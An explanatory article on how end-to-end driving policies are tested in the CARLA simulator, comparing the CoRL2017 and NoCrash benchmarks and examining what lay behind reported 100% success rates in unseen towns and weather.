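# Success rates in end-to-end driving: how navigation tests are designed and what results in unseen conditions show

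## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what does a navigation test ask of it?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor input, usually together with a route instruction, into vehicle controls or a short planned path. Researchers often test such a policy by placing it at a starting point in a simulated town and giving it a destination. They repeat this with other pairs of points and report the success rate, which is the share of runs that ended in success. Some papers report a success rate of 100%, sometimes for towns or weather that the training data did not contain. How much such a figure proves depends on what the policy had to do and what the testers counted as success.

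### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving systems as a chain of modules. Perception software finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, prediction software estimates where other road users will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, this division is appealing because each module has a clear technical objective and failures are fairly easy to interpret. However, a perception module can score well on object detection and still leave out information the planner needs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also lists the spread of errors from module to module among the design's main weaknesses.

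*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) compares learned policies with a small modular system. In that system, a segmentation network assigned each pixel of the camera image to a class such as road, lane marking or moving object. A rule-based planner then switched between five states (following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection, stopping for a hazard) and set waypoints, which are positions for the car to reach in the near future. A conventional feedback controller steered towards them at about 20 km/h. The system drove well when the segmentation worked, but it failed completely when the segmentation could not find a drivable path, because the planner then had no basis for setting waypoints.

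An end-to-end policy replaces this chain with one learned mapping. The version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested took a camera image, the car's speed and a turn command as inputs, and produced steering, throttle and brake commands. Nobody labelled lane markings or pedestrians for the network. Pomerleau's ALVINN network mapped images of the road to steering commands in the 1980s, and PilotNet revived the idea in 2016 with a modern convolutional network on real roads.

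The term has since widened. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the mapping from inputs to outputs for the final driving action or path, even if the network produces a map or detected objects along the way. The usual output has also changed, from steering and pedal values to waypoints or a trajectory, which a separate controller follows. Engineers can check a path against road edges and other vehicles before the car takes it, which they cannot easily do with a steering angle alone. But the controller now affects every test result, and its design can hide weaknesses in the policy.

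### Imitation learning and the problem of drift

Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. (The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a policy by trial and error against a reward.) In the simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, an expert drives while a computer records pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a network F to make the sum

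Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ measures the gap between the network's action and the expert's, for instance the squared difference between two steering angles. The expert need not be a person. For their imitation policy Dosovitskiy and colleagues took 80% of the demonstrations from an automated driver with privileged information, meaning simulator data that a real vehicle would not have, such as the exact positions of all other road users.

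This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the examples met in use resemble the training data. That is often reasonable for a network that labels photographs, since a wrong label on one photograph does not alter the next. In driving, a steering error changes the next image by moving the car slightly off the expert's line, where the recordings hold few or no examples and the next error is likely to be larger. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a case of covariate shift, a type of distribution shift, or mismatch between training and deployment data. The cloning case differs from others because the policy causes the mismatch itself, even in a town and weather it has been trained on.

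Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that a policy π errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert met, that a drive has T steps, and that each step can cost at most 1. If J stands for the expected total cost of a drive and π* for the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

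The bound grows with the square of T because a first error can come at any of T steps and can spoil every step after it. At ten decisions a second, a drive of 100 seconds has 1,000 steps. With an error probability of one in 10,000, an average drive would have 0.1 extra bad steps if errors had no after-effects, but the bound allows 100. Some constructed problems reach this worst case. If the policy keeps its low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and a single mistake takes only a few steps to repair, the number of extra bad steps grows in proportion to T.

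More recordings of good driving do not necessarily improve a driving policy. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovery from a mistake. In their method, DAgger, the controller drives, the expert supplies the correct steering for the situations it encountered, and the controller is retrained with those corrections added to the data. After 15 rounds, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart no longer fell off.

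### Why a policy needs a route instruction

Imitation has a different problem at junctions. The same camera image can precede a left turn, a right turn or no turn, depending on where the expert was going. The image doesn't show the destination, so no function from images to actions fits the data. A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of the recorded actions, which may not follow any road. Pomerleau had already noticed that ALVINN's steering could oscillate at a fork. PilotNet avoided the problem by having the network follow lanes and roads, and having a human driver take over to change lanes or turn onto another road.

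Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, added the driver's intended direction as an input. During recording, the driver pressed a button when approaching an intersection to show which way the car was about to go. The four commands were continue (follow the lane), left, straight and right, with the last three applying to the next intersection. Each training example held an observation oᵢ, a command cᵢ and an action aᵢ, and training minimised Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ). In use, a passenger or route planner supplies the command, and the network controls the car.

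The paper tests two ways of giving the network the command. The first adds the command as an input alongside the image and speed, but nothing forces the network to use it. The second is a branched design, in which shared layers process the image and speed, and the command selects one of several output branches. Each command has its own branch, so one can specialise in following the lane and another in right turns.

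All versions of the driving policy learned from two hours of human driving in one simulated town and were tested there and in a second town. Each town had 50 pairs of start and goal points, with the start at least 1 km from the goal. A run succeeded if the car reached the goal within a time limit.

| Policy of Codevilla and colleagues | Success, Town 1 (training) | Success, Town 2 (new) |
|---|---|---|
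| No instruction | 20% | 26% |
| Arrow pointing to the goal | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% |
| Branched, without recovery data | 56% | 22% |
| Branched, without image augmentation | 80% | 0% |

(For the policy without instruction in Town 2, the paper's text has 24% but its table has 26%.) The policy given an arrow had the exact direction to the goal at every moment, but it did little better than the one with no instruction because it eventually left the road to take a short cut.

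The training set included recovery data to teach the network to correct drift. For about 12 of the 120 minutes, software slowly pushed the steering off course and the driver brought the car back. From these segments, the network learned only from the driver's corrections. Training also used image augmentation, which means random changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. Without it, the success rate fell by 8 percentage points in the training town and to zero in the other town. The method was also tested on a small robotic truck.

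The test also measured how far each policy drove between errors such as collisions and lane departures, and the policies ranked differently on this measure than on success rate. In Town 1, the policy without instruction drove 5.76 km between errors, compared with 2.34 km for the branched policy. It drove farther between errors because it had no goal to reach and usually took the easier way at each junction.

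### One episode in CARLA

The towns in these experiments are part of CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on a commercial game engine. The first release had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and a choice of weather and lighting. CARLA's server simulates the town and renders images of it. A client program sends driving commands to the server and receives sensor readings. The policy runs on the client side.

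An episode is one test run from a start point to a goal. The tester chooses the two points, the weather and the number of other vehicles and pedestrians, and the server places the car at the start. A route planner then searches the road network with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and outputs an instruction for each intersection: turn left, turn right or don't turn. The plan contains no geometry, so the policy has to work out from the image where the lane runs and how sharply it bends.

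After that a loop begins. The server renders a frame from a forward-facing camera, 800 by 600 pixels in the imitation policy of 2017. The client crops the frame, shrinks it to 200 by 88 pixels and passes it to the network with the current speed. The planner's current command selects the branch of the network. The network returns a steering value between −1 and 1 and throttle and brake values between 0 and 1. The server applies them, moves the car and the surrounding traffic forward by a fraction of a second, and renders the next frame. In the navigation tasks of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the goal in Town 1 was 770 m away on average. At 20 km/h and ten frames a second, the loop runs nearly 1,400 times over that distance, without human correction.

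The episode succeeds if the car reaches the goal and fails if time runs out first. In the original CARLA test, a crash is logged and the car drives on. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced the NoCrash benchmark, in which a crash ends the episode as a failure. Logged driving errors are called infractions. The original test recorded five types: contact with a pedestrian, contact with another car, contact with a static object, having more than 30% of the car's footprint on the sidewalk, and having more than 30% of it in an oncoming lane. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

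Chance affects a policy's score through both testing and training. CARLA places the other vehicles and the pedestrians at random, but the tester can repeat the same traffic by reusing the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Training also has a seed, since it starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Codevilla and colleagues found that changing either the starting parameters or the order of examples could markedly alter how well a policy handled new conditions, even with the same training data. One trained network's score may therefore be higher or lower than the method typically produces.

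### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

An episode in CARLA is a closed-loop test, because the policy's actions change what it receives next. An open-loop test needs no simulator. The tester runs the policy on recorded driving and compares its outputs with what the human or automated expert did. The next frame is always the recorded one, whatever the policy outputs, so drift cannot occur in the test. Open-loop tests are popular because they are cheap, repeatable and can use real footage.

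Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 policies for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and compared their steering errors on recorded data with their success rates in CARLA. Among the better half of the policies, in a new town with new weather, the correlation between the two had a strength of only 0.39 (1 would be perfect). It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed. Of two policies with similar prediction errors, one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such errors are brief, so they hardly change an average over hours of recording.

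Some tests fall between the two types. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the policy drives in simulation while the other vehicles repeat paths recorded from real traffic. Its errors accumulate as they would on the road, but the other vehicles don't brake for it.

Even in a fully closed-loop test, a success rate can't be interpreted without the success rule and the test conditions. A drive that hits another car can pass under one rule and fail under another, and the same network can complete 80% of its episodes in one town and none in another. A report should also give the number of episodes, because 100% can mean 25 successes in 25 runs or 1,000 in 1,000.

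## How do the original town-driving tests work, and what do they count as success?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published a navigation test together with the CARLA simulator in 2017. Researchers call it the original CARLA benchmark or CoRL2017, after the Conference on Robot Learning, where the paper appeared. Two years later, Codevilla and colleagues published NoCrash, which uses the same two towns and bases its routes on those of CoRL2017 but has a stricter rule for success. The best policy in their paper completed 90% of its runs in traffic on CoRL2017 and 24% on the hardest NoCrash task, both in a town and weather that its training data did not contain.

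### Tasks, towns and weather in CoRL2017

CoRL2017 has four tasks. In the first, the goal lies straight ahead of the start, and in the second it is one turn away. The third, called Navigation, puts no restriction on where the goal lies, so a route can include several turns. These three tasks take place on empty roads. The fourth repeats Navigation with other cars and pedestrians. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same policy for all four tasks without adjusting it.

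| Task | Traffic | Average route, Town 1 | Average route, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | None | 200 m | 100 m |
| One turn | None | 400 m | 170 m |
| Navigation | None | 770 m | 360 m |
| Navigation with dynamic obstacles | Cars and pedestrians | 770 m | 360 m |

Town 1 is used for training and Town 2, which has about half as much road, for testing. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2019) reports 11 intersections in Town 1 and eight in Town 2. Every road in both towns has one lane in each direction, separated by a double continuous line, so no route requires a lane change.

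The test uses six of the 18 combinations of weather and lighting that the simulator offered. Four are used in training: a clear day, a clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime after rain. The other two, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, appear only in testing. Two towns and two sets of weather give four test conditions: training conditions, new weather, new town, and new town with new weather. Even under training conditions, the start and goal points differ from those in the training data.

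The sources give different numbers of episodes. The 2017 paper reports 25 for each combination of task, town and weather set. But a success rate over 25 episodes must be a multiple of 4%, and the paper reports one of 83%. *Driving Benchmark Structure*, in CARLA's documentation, gives 25 routes per task, each repeated in six weathers, which makes 4 × 25 × 6 = 600 episodes per town. On this count, which Xiao and colleagues also use, each success rate is based on 100 episodes in the four training weathers or 50 in the two test weathers, all on the same 25 routes.

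### The time budget and the success rule

The time budget in CoRL2017 is the time that the car would need to drive the best route at 10 km/h. For a route of length d,

T = d / (10 km/h).

At 10 km/h, the time limit for an average Navigation route is about 130 seconds in Town 2, where the route is 360 m long, and about 277 seconds in Town 1. A car driving at 20 km/h covers the 360 m in 65 seconds, so it can stand still for another 65 seconds and still arrive on time. The limit therefore rules out policies that get lost, get stuck or stop for long periods, but a policy that keeps moving in the right direction can meet it easily.

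The policy may ignore speed limits and traffic lights. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a collision doesn't end the episode, so it lowers the success rate only if the car then runs out of time. A car that gets stuck against a building will fail, but one that hits another vehicle and can drive on may still succeed. If the car hits a pedestrian, CARLA deletes the pedestrian and creates a new one elsewhere after a short interval, so the pedestrian doesn't block the road. A policy could run every red light, mount the sidewalk and hit a pedestrian, and the episode would still count as a success as long as the car reached the goal within its 130 seconds.

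Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported infractions separately, as the average distance driven between two infractions of the same type, and only for the fourth task. Each infraction lasts at most two seconds, so a car that spends ten seconds on the sidewalk commits five. The benchmark software that the CARLA team later released counts a collision only if the impact exceeds a threshold, according to CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, whereas in the paper any contact was enough. The software's default threshold for driving in the other lane is 40% of the car's area, compared with 30% in the paper. Infraction figures from the paper and the software are therefore not quite comparable, even for the same drive.

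The software also reports how far, on average, the car got towards its goal. The success rate doesn't include this progress, so a run that ends just short of the goal counts the same as one that ends at the first corner.

### The first results

Besides the modular system and the imitation policy, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a policy that learned by reinforcement. The imitation policy had these success rates:

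| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| One turn | 89% | 90% | 59% | 48% |
| Navigation | 86% | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| Navigation with dynamic obstacles | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |

None of the three systems completed every run even on a straight, empty road under training conditions. The paper attributes this to variation in the camera images, which is greater than the simple task suggests because the test covers four weather conditions and the car never follows exactly the same path as in training.

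New weather barely lowered the imitation policy's success rate on Navigation, from 86% to 84%. In the new town it fell to 40%, although the routes there are less than half as long. There was no such drop on the Straight task in the new town, so the policy's difficulty began when the car had to turn.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, which covered four weathers but only one town and included none of Town 2's textures and 3D models. They expected training in more varied surroundings to help, but didn't test this. The modular system's results give their explanation some indirect support. Its perception network had also learned from images of Town 1, and its success rate on Navigation fell even further in Town 2, from 80% to 24%, because of segmentation failures. The same system improved to 94% under new weather because its perception happened to work better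 in the two test weathers, so new weather was not necessarily harder.

The reinforcement learning policy completed only 14% of the Navigation runs under training conditions and 3% in the new town. It had trained on about 12 days of simulated driving, compared with 14 hours of demonstrations for the imitation policy. Among several possible reasons, the paper mentions that the simulator was too slow for an extensive search for good training settings.

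The paper's best-known result is the fall from 86% to 40%, but the fall was smaller when the test was repeated. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), which announced the benchmark software, reports three new runs with the imitation policy. The policy averaged 83% on Navigation under training conditions, 76% in new weather and 61% in the new town. The new town still lowered the success rate more than the new weather did, but by 22 points instead of 46. The developers called the results very close to the original ones and attributed the differences to chance and slightly different textures. Chance in the test runs can hardly explain the gap between 40% and 61%, since the standard deviation over the three runs was 1.7 points. If the textures explain it, a minor change in the town's appearance shifted the success rate by about 20 points.

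Traffic seems to have made little difference, lowering the imitation policy's success rate by three points in the training town and two in the new one. The infraction log for the same runs is less favourable, because it shows collisions that the success rate does not. Under training conditions, the policy drove an average of 3.26 km between collisions with cars, 5.38 km between collisions with static objects and 6.35 km between collisions with pedestrians. Combined, that is about one collision every 1.5 km, or one for every two routes of average length, even though the success rate was 83%. In the new town, the same calculation gives a collision about every 210 m. These averages include the failed runs, and a car that keeps pushing against a wall adds a new collision every two seconds, so the collisions are not spread evenly over the episodes.

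### NoCrash

Codevilla and colleagues argued that CoRL2017 mostly tests whether a policy can keep to its lane and make right-angled turns. They also considered its infraction counts inaccurate, because the episode continues after an error. If a car leaves the road and then hits something, it isn't clear whether to count one infraction or two. On real roads, a safety driver takes over when a test car does something dangerous and brings it back to a safe position. NoCrash does something similar by ending the episode after a crash, so that the policy starts its next route from a safe position.

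The test uses 25 of the CoRL2017 Navigation routes, leaving out those whose start and end points were too close together. The policy drives each route at three traffic densities: Empty (no other road users), Regular (a moderate number of cars and pedestrians) and Dense (heavy traffic and many pedestrians). The two towns and four training weathers are the same as in CoRL2017, but one of the two test weathers is a wet road at sunset instead of a cloudy day.

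An episode succeeds if the car reaches the goal within the time limit without a collision above a fixed magnitude, regardless of who caused the collision or whether the car could have driven on. Lighter contact doesn't end the episode. The time limit is more generous than before. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the time needed to drive the route at 5 km/h. A 360 m route therefore has a limit of about 260 seconds, which leaves time to wait at lights and behind other cars.

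The software also records how often the car crosses a light on red. This doesn't end the episode unless a collision follows.

### How the same policies fared on both tests

Codevilla and colleagues tested several existing policies on NoCrash alongside their own, CILRS. CILRS is an imitation policy that uses the branched design of 2017 with two main additions. Its image network is much deeper and was pretrained to classify photographs, and during training the policy also predicts the car's speed from the image. By default, it learned from ten hours of driving in Town 1 by an automated expert with privileged information.

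| Test and task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL2017, Straight | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| CoRL2017, One turn | 92% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| CoRL2017, Navigation | 95% | 96% | 69% | 92% |
| CoRL2017, Navigation with dynamic obstacles | 92% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| NoCrash, Empty | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| NoCrash, Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
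| NoCrash, Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

The earlier imitation policy's success rate was also lower on NoCrash. In a new town with new weather, it completed 42% of the CoRL2017 runs with traffic, but on NoCrash it completed 13% in regular traffic and 2% in dense traffic. The success rates of two rival methods, which used extra information in training, fell from 64% and 62% on CoRL2017 to between 10% and 14% in dense traffic on NoCrash.

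The two tests differ in their collision rule, amount of traffic, time limit, some of their routes and one of their weathers. The researchers also chose the best of five training seeds for the CoRL2017 comparison, whereas the NoCrash figures are averages over three test runs. Results on empty roads help to separate the effects of these differences. CoRL2017's Navigation task and NoCrash's Empty task are nearly the same apart from the collision rule and the time limit, and CILRS's scores on the two were within three points of each other in all four conditions. The stricter rule therefore made almost no difference to this policy when there was no traffic. Its scores fell when traffic was added. CoRL2017 had included little traffic and had no direct penalty for hitting it.

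The older imitation policy, by contrast, succeeded less often on NoCrash. On empty roads, with both town and weather new, its success rate was 44% on CoRL2017 and 24% on NoCrash. Two thirds of its NoCrash runs in these conditions ended in a collision with a static object. CoRL2017 logs such collisions but lets the car continue, which may explain part of the higher score.

The causes of CILRS's failures in dense traffic are clearer. Under training conditions, about 43% of its runs succeeded, 24% ended when the car hit a pedestrian, 18% when it hit another vehicle and 13% when it hit something else. Only about 1% ran out of time. Almost every failure was therefore a collision, which CoRL2017 records but does not count as a failure.

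The time limit matters more for a fault that Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem, in which a car stops and may never start again. A stationary car commits no infractions, so in these tests it fails only because of the time limit. The problem arises because when the expert is stopped at a red light or behind another car, its next recorded action is nearly always to stay stopped. A network can learn from this to apply no throttle whenever its speed is zero. Speed prediction in CILRS was meant to reduce this effect but did not remove it. When CILRS was trained on 100 hours of driving instead of ten, its success rate on empty roads in the new town and weather fell from about 90% to 55%, and the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%.

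On both tests, CILRS did much better when the town and weather were both new than when only the town was new. Its success rate was 92% against 69% on CoRL2017's Navigation task, and 90% against 66% on NoCrash's empty roads. Codevilla and colleagues note that one would expect the combined condition to be the hardest, and that earlier work had found the same discrepancy. Adding new factors evidently does not always make a test harder, and an average over the four conditions would hide this.

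The figures also come from version 0.8.4 of the CARLA simulator. Chen and colleagues later ran CILRS on version 0.9.5, in which the pedestrians did not work, and it completed 67% of the dense-traffic runs in the new town and weather, compared with 24% on version 0.8.4. NoCrash results are comparable only if they come from the same version.

### Red lights

The appendix of the NoCrash paper gives the share of traffic lights that each policy crossed on red, measured on empty roads. (The paper's running text has "green" at one point, but the table's caption and the discussion treat the figures as violations.)

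| Policy | Training conditions | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy of 2017 | 83% | 82% |
| CILRS, 10 hours of data | 47% | 64% |
| CILRS, 100 hours of data | 27% | 78% |

The first policy had never seen an expert stop for a red light, so its figures are roughly those of a car that ignores the lights. CILRS did better than this baseline in the training town, where it had learned to stop at some lights, and training on ten times as much data improved this considerably. In the new town, most of the improvement disappeared, and the policy trained on more data ran more red lights than the one trained on less.

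Running a red light does not in itself count as a failure. In the new town and weather, CILRS trained on ten hours of data completed 90% of its runs on empty roads and crossed 64% of the traffic lights on red. With no cross traffic, running a light can't cause a collision with another vehicle. A policy that never stops for lights even has a slight advantage here, since it saves time and avoids the risk of not starting again. On busier roads, running a light can cause a crash, which NoCrash counts as a failure.

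Codevilla and colleagues thought it promising that the network obeyed traffic lights even some of the time, since nobody had programmed it to recognise them. But a NoCrash success means only that the car arrived in time without a substantial collision. The later driving score combines arrival and infractions in a single figure, which neither test does.

### What each test counts, logs or ignores

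In the table, "fails" means the event ends the episode as a failure, and "logged" means it appears in a separate result but doesn't change the success rate.

| Event | CoRL2017 | NoCrash |
|---|---|---|
| Car does not reach the goal in time | Fails; limit based on 10 km/h | Fails; limit based on 5 km/h |
| Collision with a car or static object | Logged; the episode continues | Fails if the impact exceeds a threshold |
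| Collision with a pedestrian | Logged; the simulator removes the pedestrian | Fails if the impact exceeds a threshold |
| Driving on the sidewalk | Logged | Does not affect success |
| Driving in the oncoming lane | Logged | Does not affect success |
| Running a red light | Ignored | Logged; fails only if a collision follows |
| Breaking the speed limit | Ignored | Does not affect success |
| Long stop without cause | Fails only if time runs out | Fails only if time runs out |

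## What lay behind the reported 100% success rates?

In 2019, the best policy in the NoCrash paper failed one in ten CoRL2017 runs when the roads had traffic and both the town and the weather were new. Over the next two years, four papers reported success rates of 100% on most or all of the CoRL2017 tasks. One of them, *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion-Based Deep Neural Network for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2020), reported 100% in static navigation tasks "in both training and unobserved circumstances". Static tasks had no other vehicles or pedestrians on the roads. The unobserved circumstances were Town 2 in two kinds of weather that the training data did not contain.

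### A policy with a camera and a depth map

The policy receives a camera image and a depth map, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The network combines the two at its input, and an encoder condenses them into features. A decoder uses these features to assign each pixel to one of five classes: lane, lane line, sidewalk, vehicle or pedestrian, and everything else. A branched driving policy uses the same features to output a steering value and a desired speed. The route command selects the branch, as in the 2017 design of Codevilla and colleagues. A conventional controller then sets the throttle and brake.

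Labelling pixels is an auxiliary task. Training penalises wrong labels as well as wrong driving commands, so the encoder has to keep information about where the road and the vehicles are, but the labels aren't used to steer the car. The correct labels came from the simulator, and the network needed them only during training.

To collect training data, Huang and colleagues had CARLA's built-in autopilot drive through Town 1 among 40 vehicles and 40 pedestrians. They kept 132,233 frames at ten per second, or about 3.7 hours of driving, compared with ten hours for CILRS. Every five seconds, software disturbed the steering for one second, and the autopilot had to steer the car back on course. They then deleted the disturbed frames and kept the corrections.

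The researchers also changed the mix of examples. In nearly 90% of the lane-following frames, the steering angle was within five degrees of straight ahead. They discarded 80% of these frames and repeated the others six times. This made fast driving more common in the data. They feared that the network would not learn to stop, so they repeated the frames with speeds below 1 m/s three times.

Unlike many other policies, the network doesn't receive the car's current speed. When the researchers added speed as an input, the car stopped for obstacles and could not start again, which is the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues had described.

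### The full results

Huang and colleagues tested the policy on both CoRL2017 and NoCrash. The last column gives the results of CILRS for comparison.

| Test and task | Training conditions | New town and weather | CILRS, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL2017, Straight | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| CoRL2017, One turn | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| CoRL2017, Navigation | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| CoRL2017, Navigation with dynamic obstacles | 98% | 94% | 90% |
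| NoCrash, Empty | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| NoCrash, Regular | 91% | 82% | 56% |
| NoCrash, Dense | 61% | 43% | 24% |

The claim about static tasks holds on both tests, so it doesn't depend on CoRL2017's lenient collision rule.

When other road users were added, the policy no longer achieved a 100% success rate in any condition. In the new town and weather, its success rate fell from 100% on empty roads to 82% in regular traffic and 43% in dense traffic. Most failures were collisions with vehicles or pedestrians. In one example, the network labelled the vehicle ahead correctly but steered wrongly in a sharp turn and crashed. In another, it failed to recognise a vehicle on its right. The researchers attribute most of the failures to scenes unlike those in the training data. They also say they expected poor results in dense traffic because they had not trained the policy to obey traffic rules.

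The improvement over CILRS is nevertheless large, particularly in regular traffic. It is smaller on CoRL2017 with traffic, where an earlier policy that also combined camera and depth images had reached the same 94%.

The table includes only two of the four test conditions that Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined. One of the missing conditions is the new town in familiar weather, which had been the hardest for CILRS.

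### What qualifies the headline

On an empty road, the policy has to keep to its lane and take the right turns, but it never has to judge whether a pedestrian will step into the road or how hard the car in front is braking. The car may well have run red lights in some of the successful runs, because none of the five pixel classes represents traffic lights and the policy was not trained to obey them. Neither test counts running a red light as a failure.

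The depth maps came from the simulator and were exact. A real car could get depth from its sensors, as Huang and colleagues argue, but they say those measurements would be less precise. They list two other obstacles to using the network on real roads: real images look different from rendered ones, and people would have to label them pixel by pixel for training. They also mention the computing power the network would need in a car.

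The choice of validation data is a less visible problem. Researchers usually set some recordings aside and monitor the network's errors on them during training. Huang and colleagues used 28,716 frames from Town 2, about 48 minutes of driving. These recordings influenced the training in three ways. If the validation error had not fallen for five epochs (passes through the training data), the software halved the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network. After 20 epochs without improvement, training stopped. The researchers then tested the version with the lowest validation error.

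The researchers fitted no weights to images of Town 2, so calling the town unobserved is partly accurate. But they selected the network that made the smallest errors there, which is a mild form of leakage. The benefit may have been small, since errors on recorded data had only weakly predicted closed-loop success in the experiments of Codevilla, López and colleagues. Measuring the benefit would require a second training run with validation data from Town 1.

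A run can only succeed or fail, so a success rate can stay at 100% while the driving gets worse. Huang and colleagues measured how far the policy's path lay from the autopilot's in successful runs. On the Navigation task, the average distance was 0.20 m under training conditions and 0.29 m in the new town and weather, although the success rate was 100% in both. The extra nine centimetres is not dangerous on a normal lane, but it is an increase of almost half. On the Straight task, the distance was practically the same in both conditions.

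Each 100% in Town 2 comes from about 50 runs, so the true failure rate could still be several percent.

### What the extra input and the extra task contributed

Huang and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of the network, one without the depth map and one without the labelling task. Under training conditions, both performed about as well as the full network. On the Navigation task in the new town and weather, the success rate was 28 percentage points lower without depth and 22 percentage points lower without labelling.

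The reduced versions failed mostly because the car stopped needlessly in the new weather. The version without labelling braked in front of a puddle, even though it had the depth map. The version without depth detected a vehicle that wasn't there. The full network avoided both mistakes.

These differences are substantial, and using Town 2 for validation is unlikely to explain them if the researchers selected all three networks in the same way. Chance is harder to rule out, because scores in new conditions can depend on the training seed and each version has only one set of results. Still, both reduced networks failed in the same recognisable way, which makes the proposed explanation more plausible than the percentages alone would.

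### Learning by cheating

"Learning by Cheating", published by Chen and colleagues in 2019, was the first paper to report a 100% success rate. The title refers to its training method, which uses two networks. Instead of camera images, the first network receives an exact map of the surrounding 64 by 64 metres, with lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learns to imitate an automated expert. The second network receives only the camera image, the car's speed and the route command, and learns to imitate the first.

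Training the second network to imitate the first, itself an imitator, helps partly because the first network can supply the correct path for any situation, including those the second network gets into through its own mistakes. This makes it possible to use DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, without a human expert. The first network can also supply a path for every possible command at each moment, so the second network learns from a single image how to turn left, turn right and go straight.

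Chen and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributed on the Navigation task in the new town and weather. A camera network that imitated the expert directly completed 20% of the runs. Training in two stages, without the method's two additions, gave 16%. Adding corrections for the network's own mistakes alone raised this to 64%, adding paths for all commands alone raised it to 96%, and adding both raised it to 100%. The low starting point is partly due to the data, which contained none of the steering disturbances that other researchers use to teach recovery.

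The training set, four hours of driving in Town 1, was about as small as that of Huang and colleagues. But the validation recordings also came from Town 1, and according to the paper, Town 2 was not used for any training or tuning. This made the evaluation a cleaner test of driving in a new town.

The abstract reports a 100% success rate on all CoRL2017 tasks, but the detailed results support this only under training conditions and in the new town (Town 2) with new weather. With traffic, the policy completed 99% of runs in Town 2 in familiar weather and 96% in Town 1 in new weather. These tests used CARLA 0.9.5, in which pedestrians did not work, so "traffic" meant only other vehicles.

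Chen and colleagues also counted collisions and red-light violations on the NoCrash routes. In most conditions, their policy had at most a tenth as many per kilometre as its predecessor, CILRS, though it did not avoid them entirely.

### The same policy on a newer simulator

CARLA 0.9.6 introduced a new rendering engine and new pedestrian behaviour. Chen and colleagues retrained their networks for this version, with 250 pedestrians in the training town, and repeated the tests. The CoRL2017 results changed little. In Town 2, the camera policy still completed between 98% and 100% of the runs on every task, but the NoCrash results there were very different.

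| NoCrash task in Town 2 | Camera policy, 0.9.5 | Camera policy, 0.9.6 | Policy with exact map, 0.9.6 | Built-in autopilot, 0.9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, training weather | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Regular, training weather | 96% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Dense, training weather | 89% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Empty, new weather | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Regular, new weather | 94% | 62% | 93% | 99% |
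| Dense, new weather | 85% | 39% | 45% | 59% |

In dense traffic and familiar weather, the camera policy's success rate fell from 89% to 51%. The policy with the exact map did no better. It scored 46%, which is within the test's margin of variation of 51%, so the camera was not the main cause of the drop. Both policies had learned a way of driving that did not cope with the new traffic.

In new weather, the camera policy's success rate on empty roads fell from 100% to 70%. The weather hardly affected the policy with the exact map, which doesn't use images. Since the two policies drive in similar ways, the 30-point drop is most likely due to perception.

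The built-in autopilot completed only about 60% of its runs in dense traffic in Town 2, although it doesn't have to perceive its surroundings. It follows hand-written rules and gets its information from the simulator's internal data. Huang and colleagues used this autopilot as the expert for their policy. If it did no better in their version of the simulator, their 43% success rate in dense traffic is closer to what the policy could have learned than it seems.

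In familiar weather, the autopilot completed 86% of the dense-traffic runs in Town 1, 26 points more than in Town 2. It had not learned from either town, so the gap means that dense traffic is harder in Town 2. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore can't explain all of the difference when a learned policy scores lower there than in its training town, as Huang and colleagues' policy did (43% against 61%).

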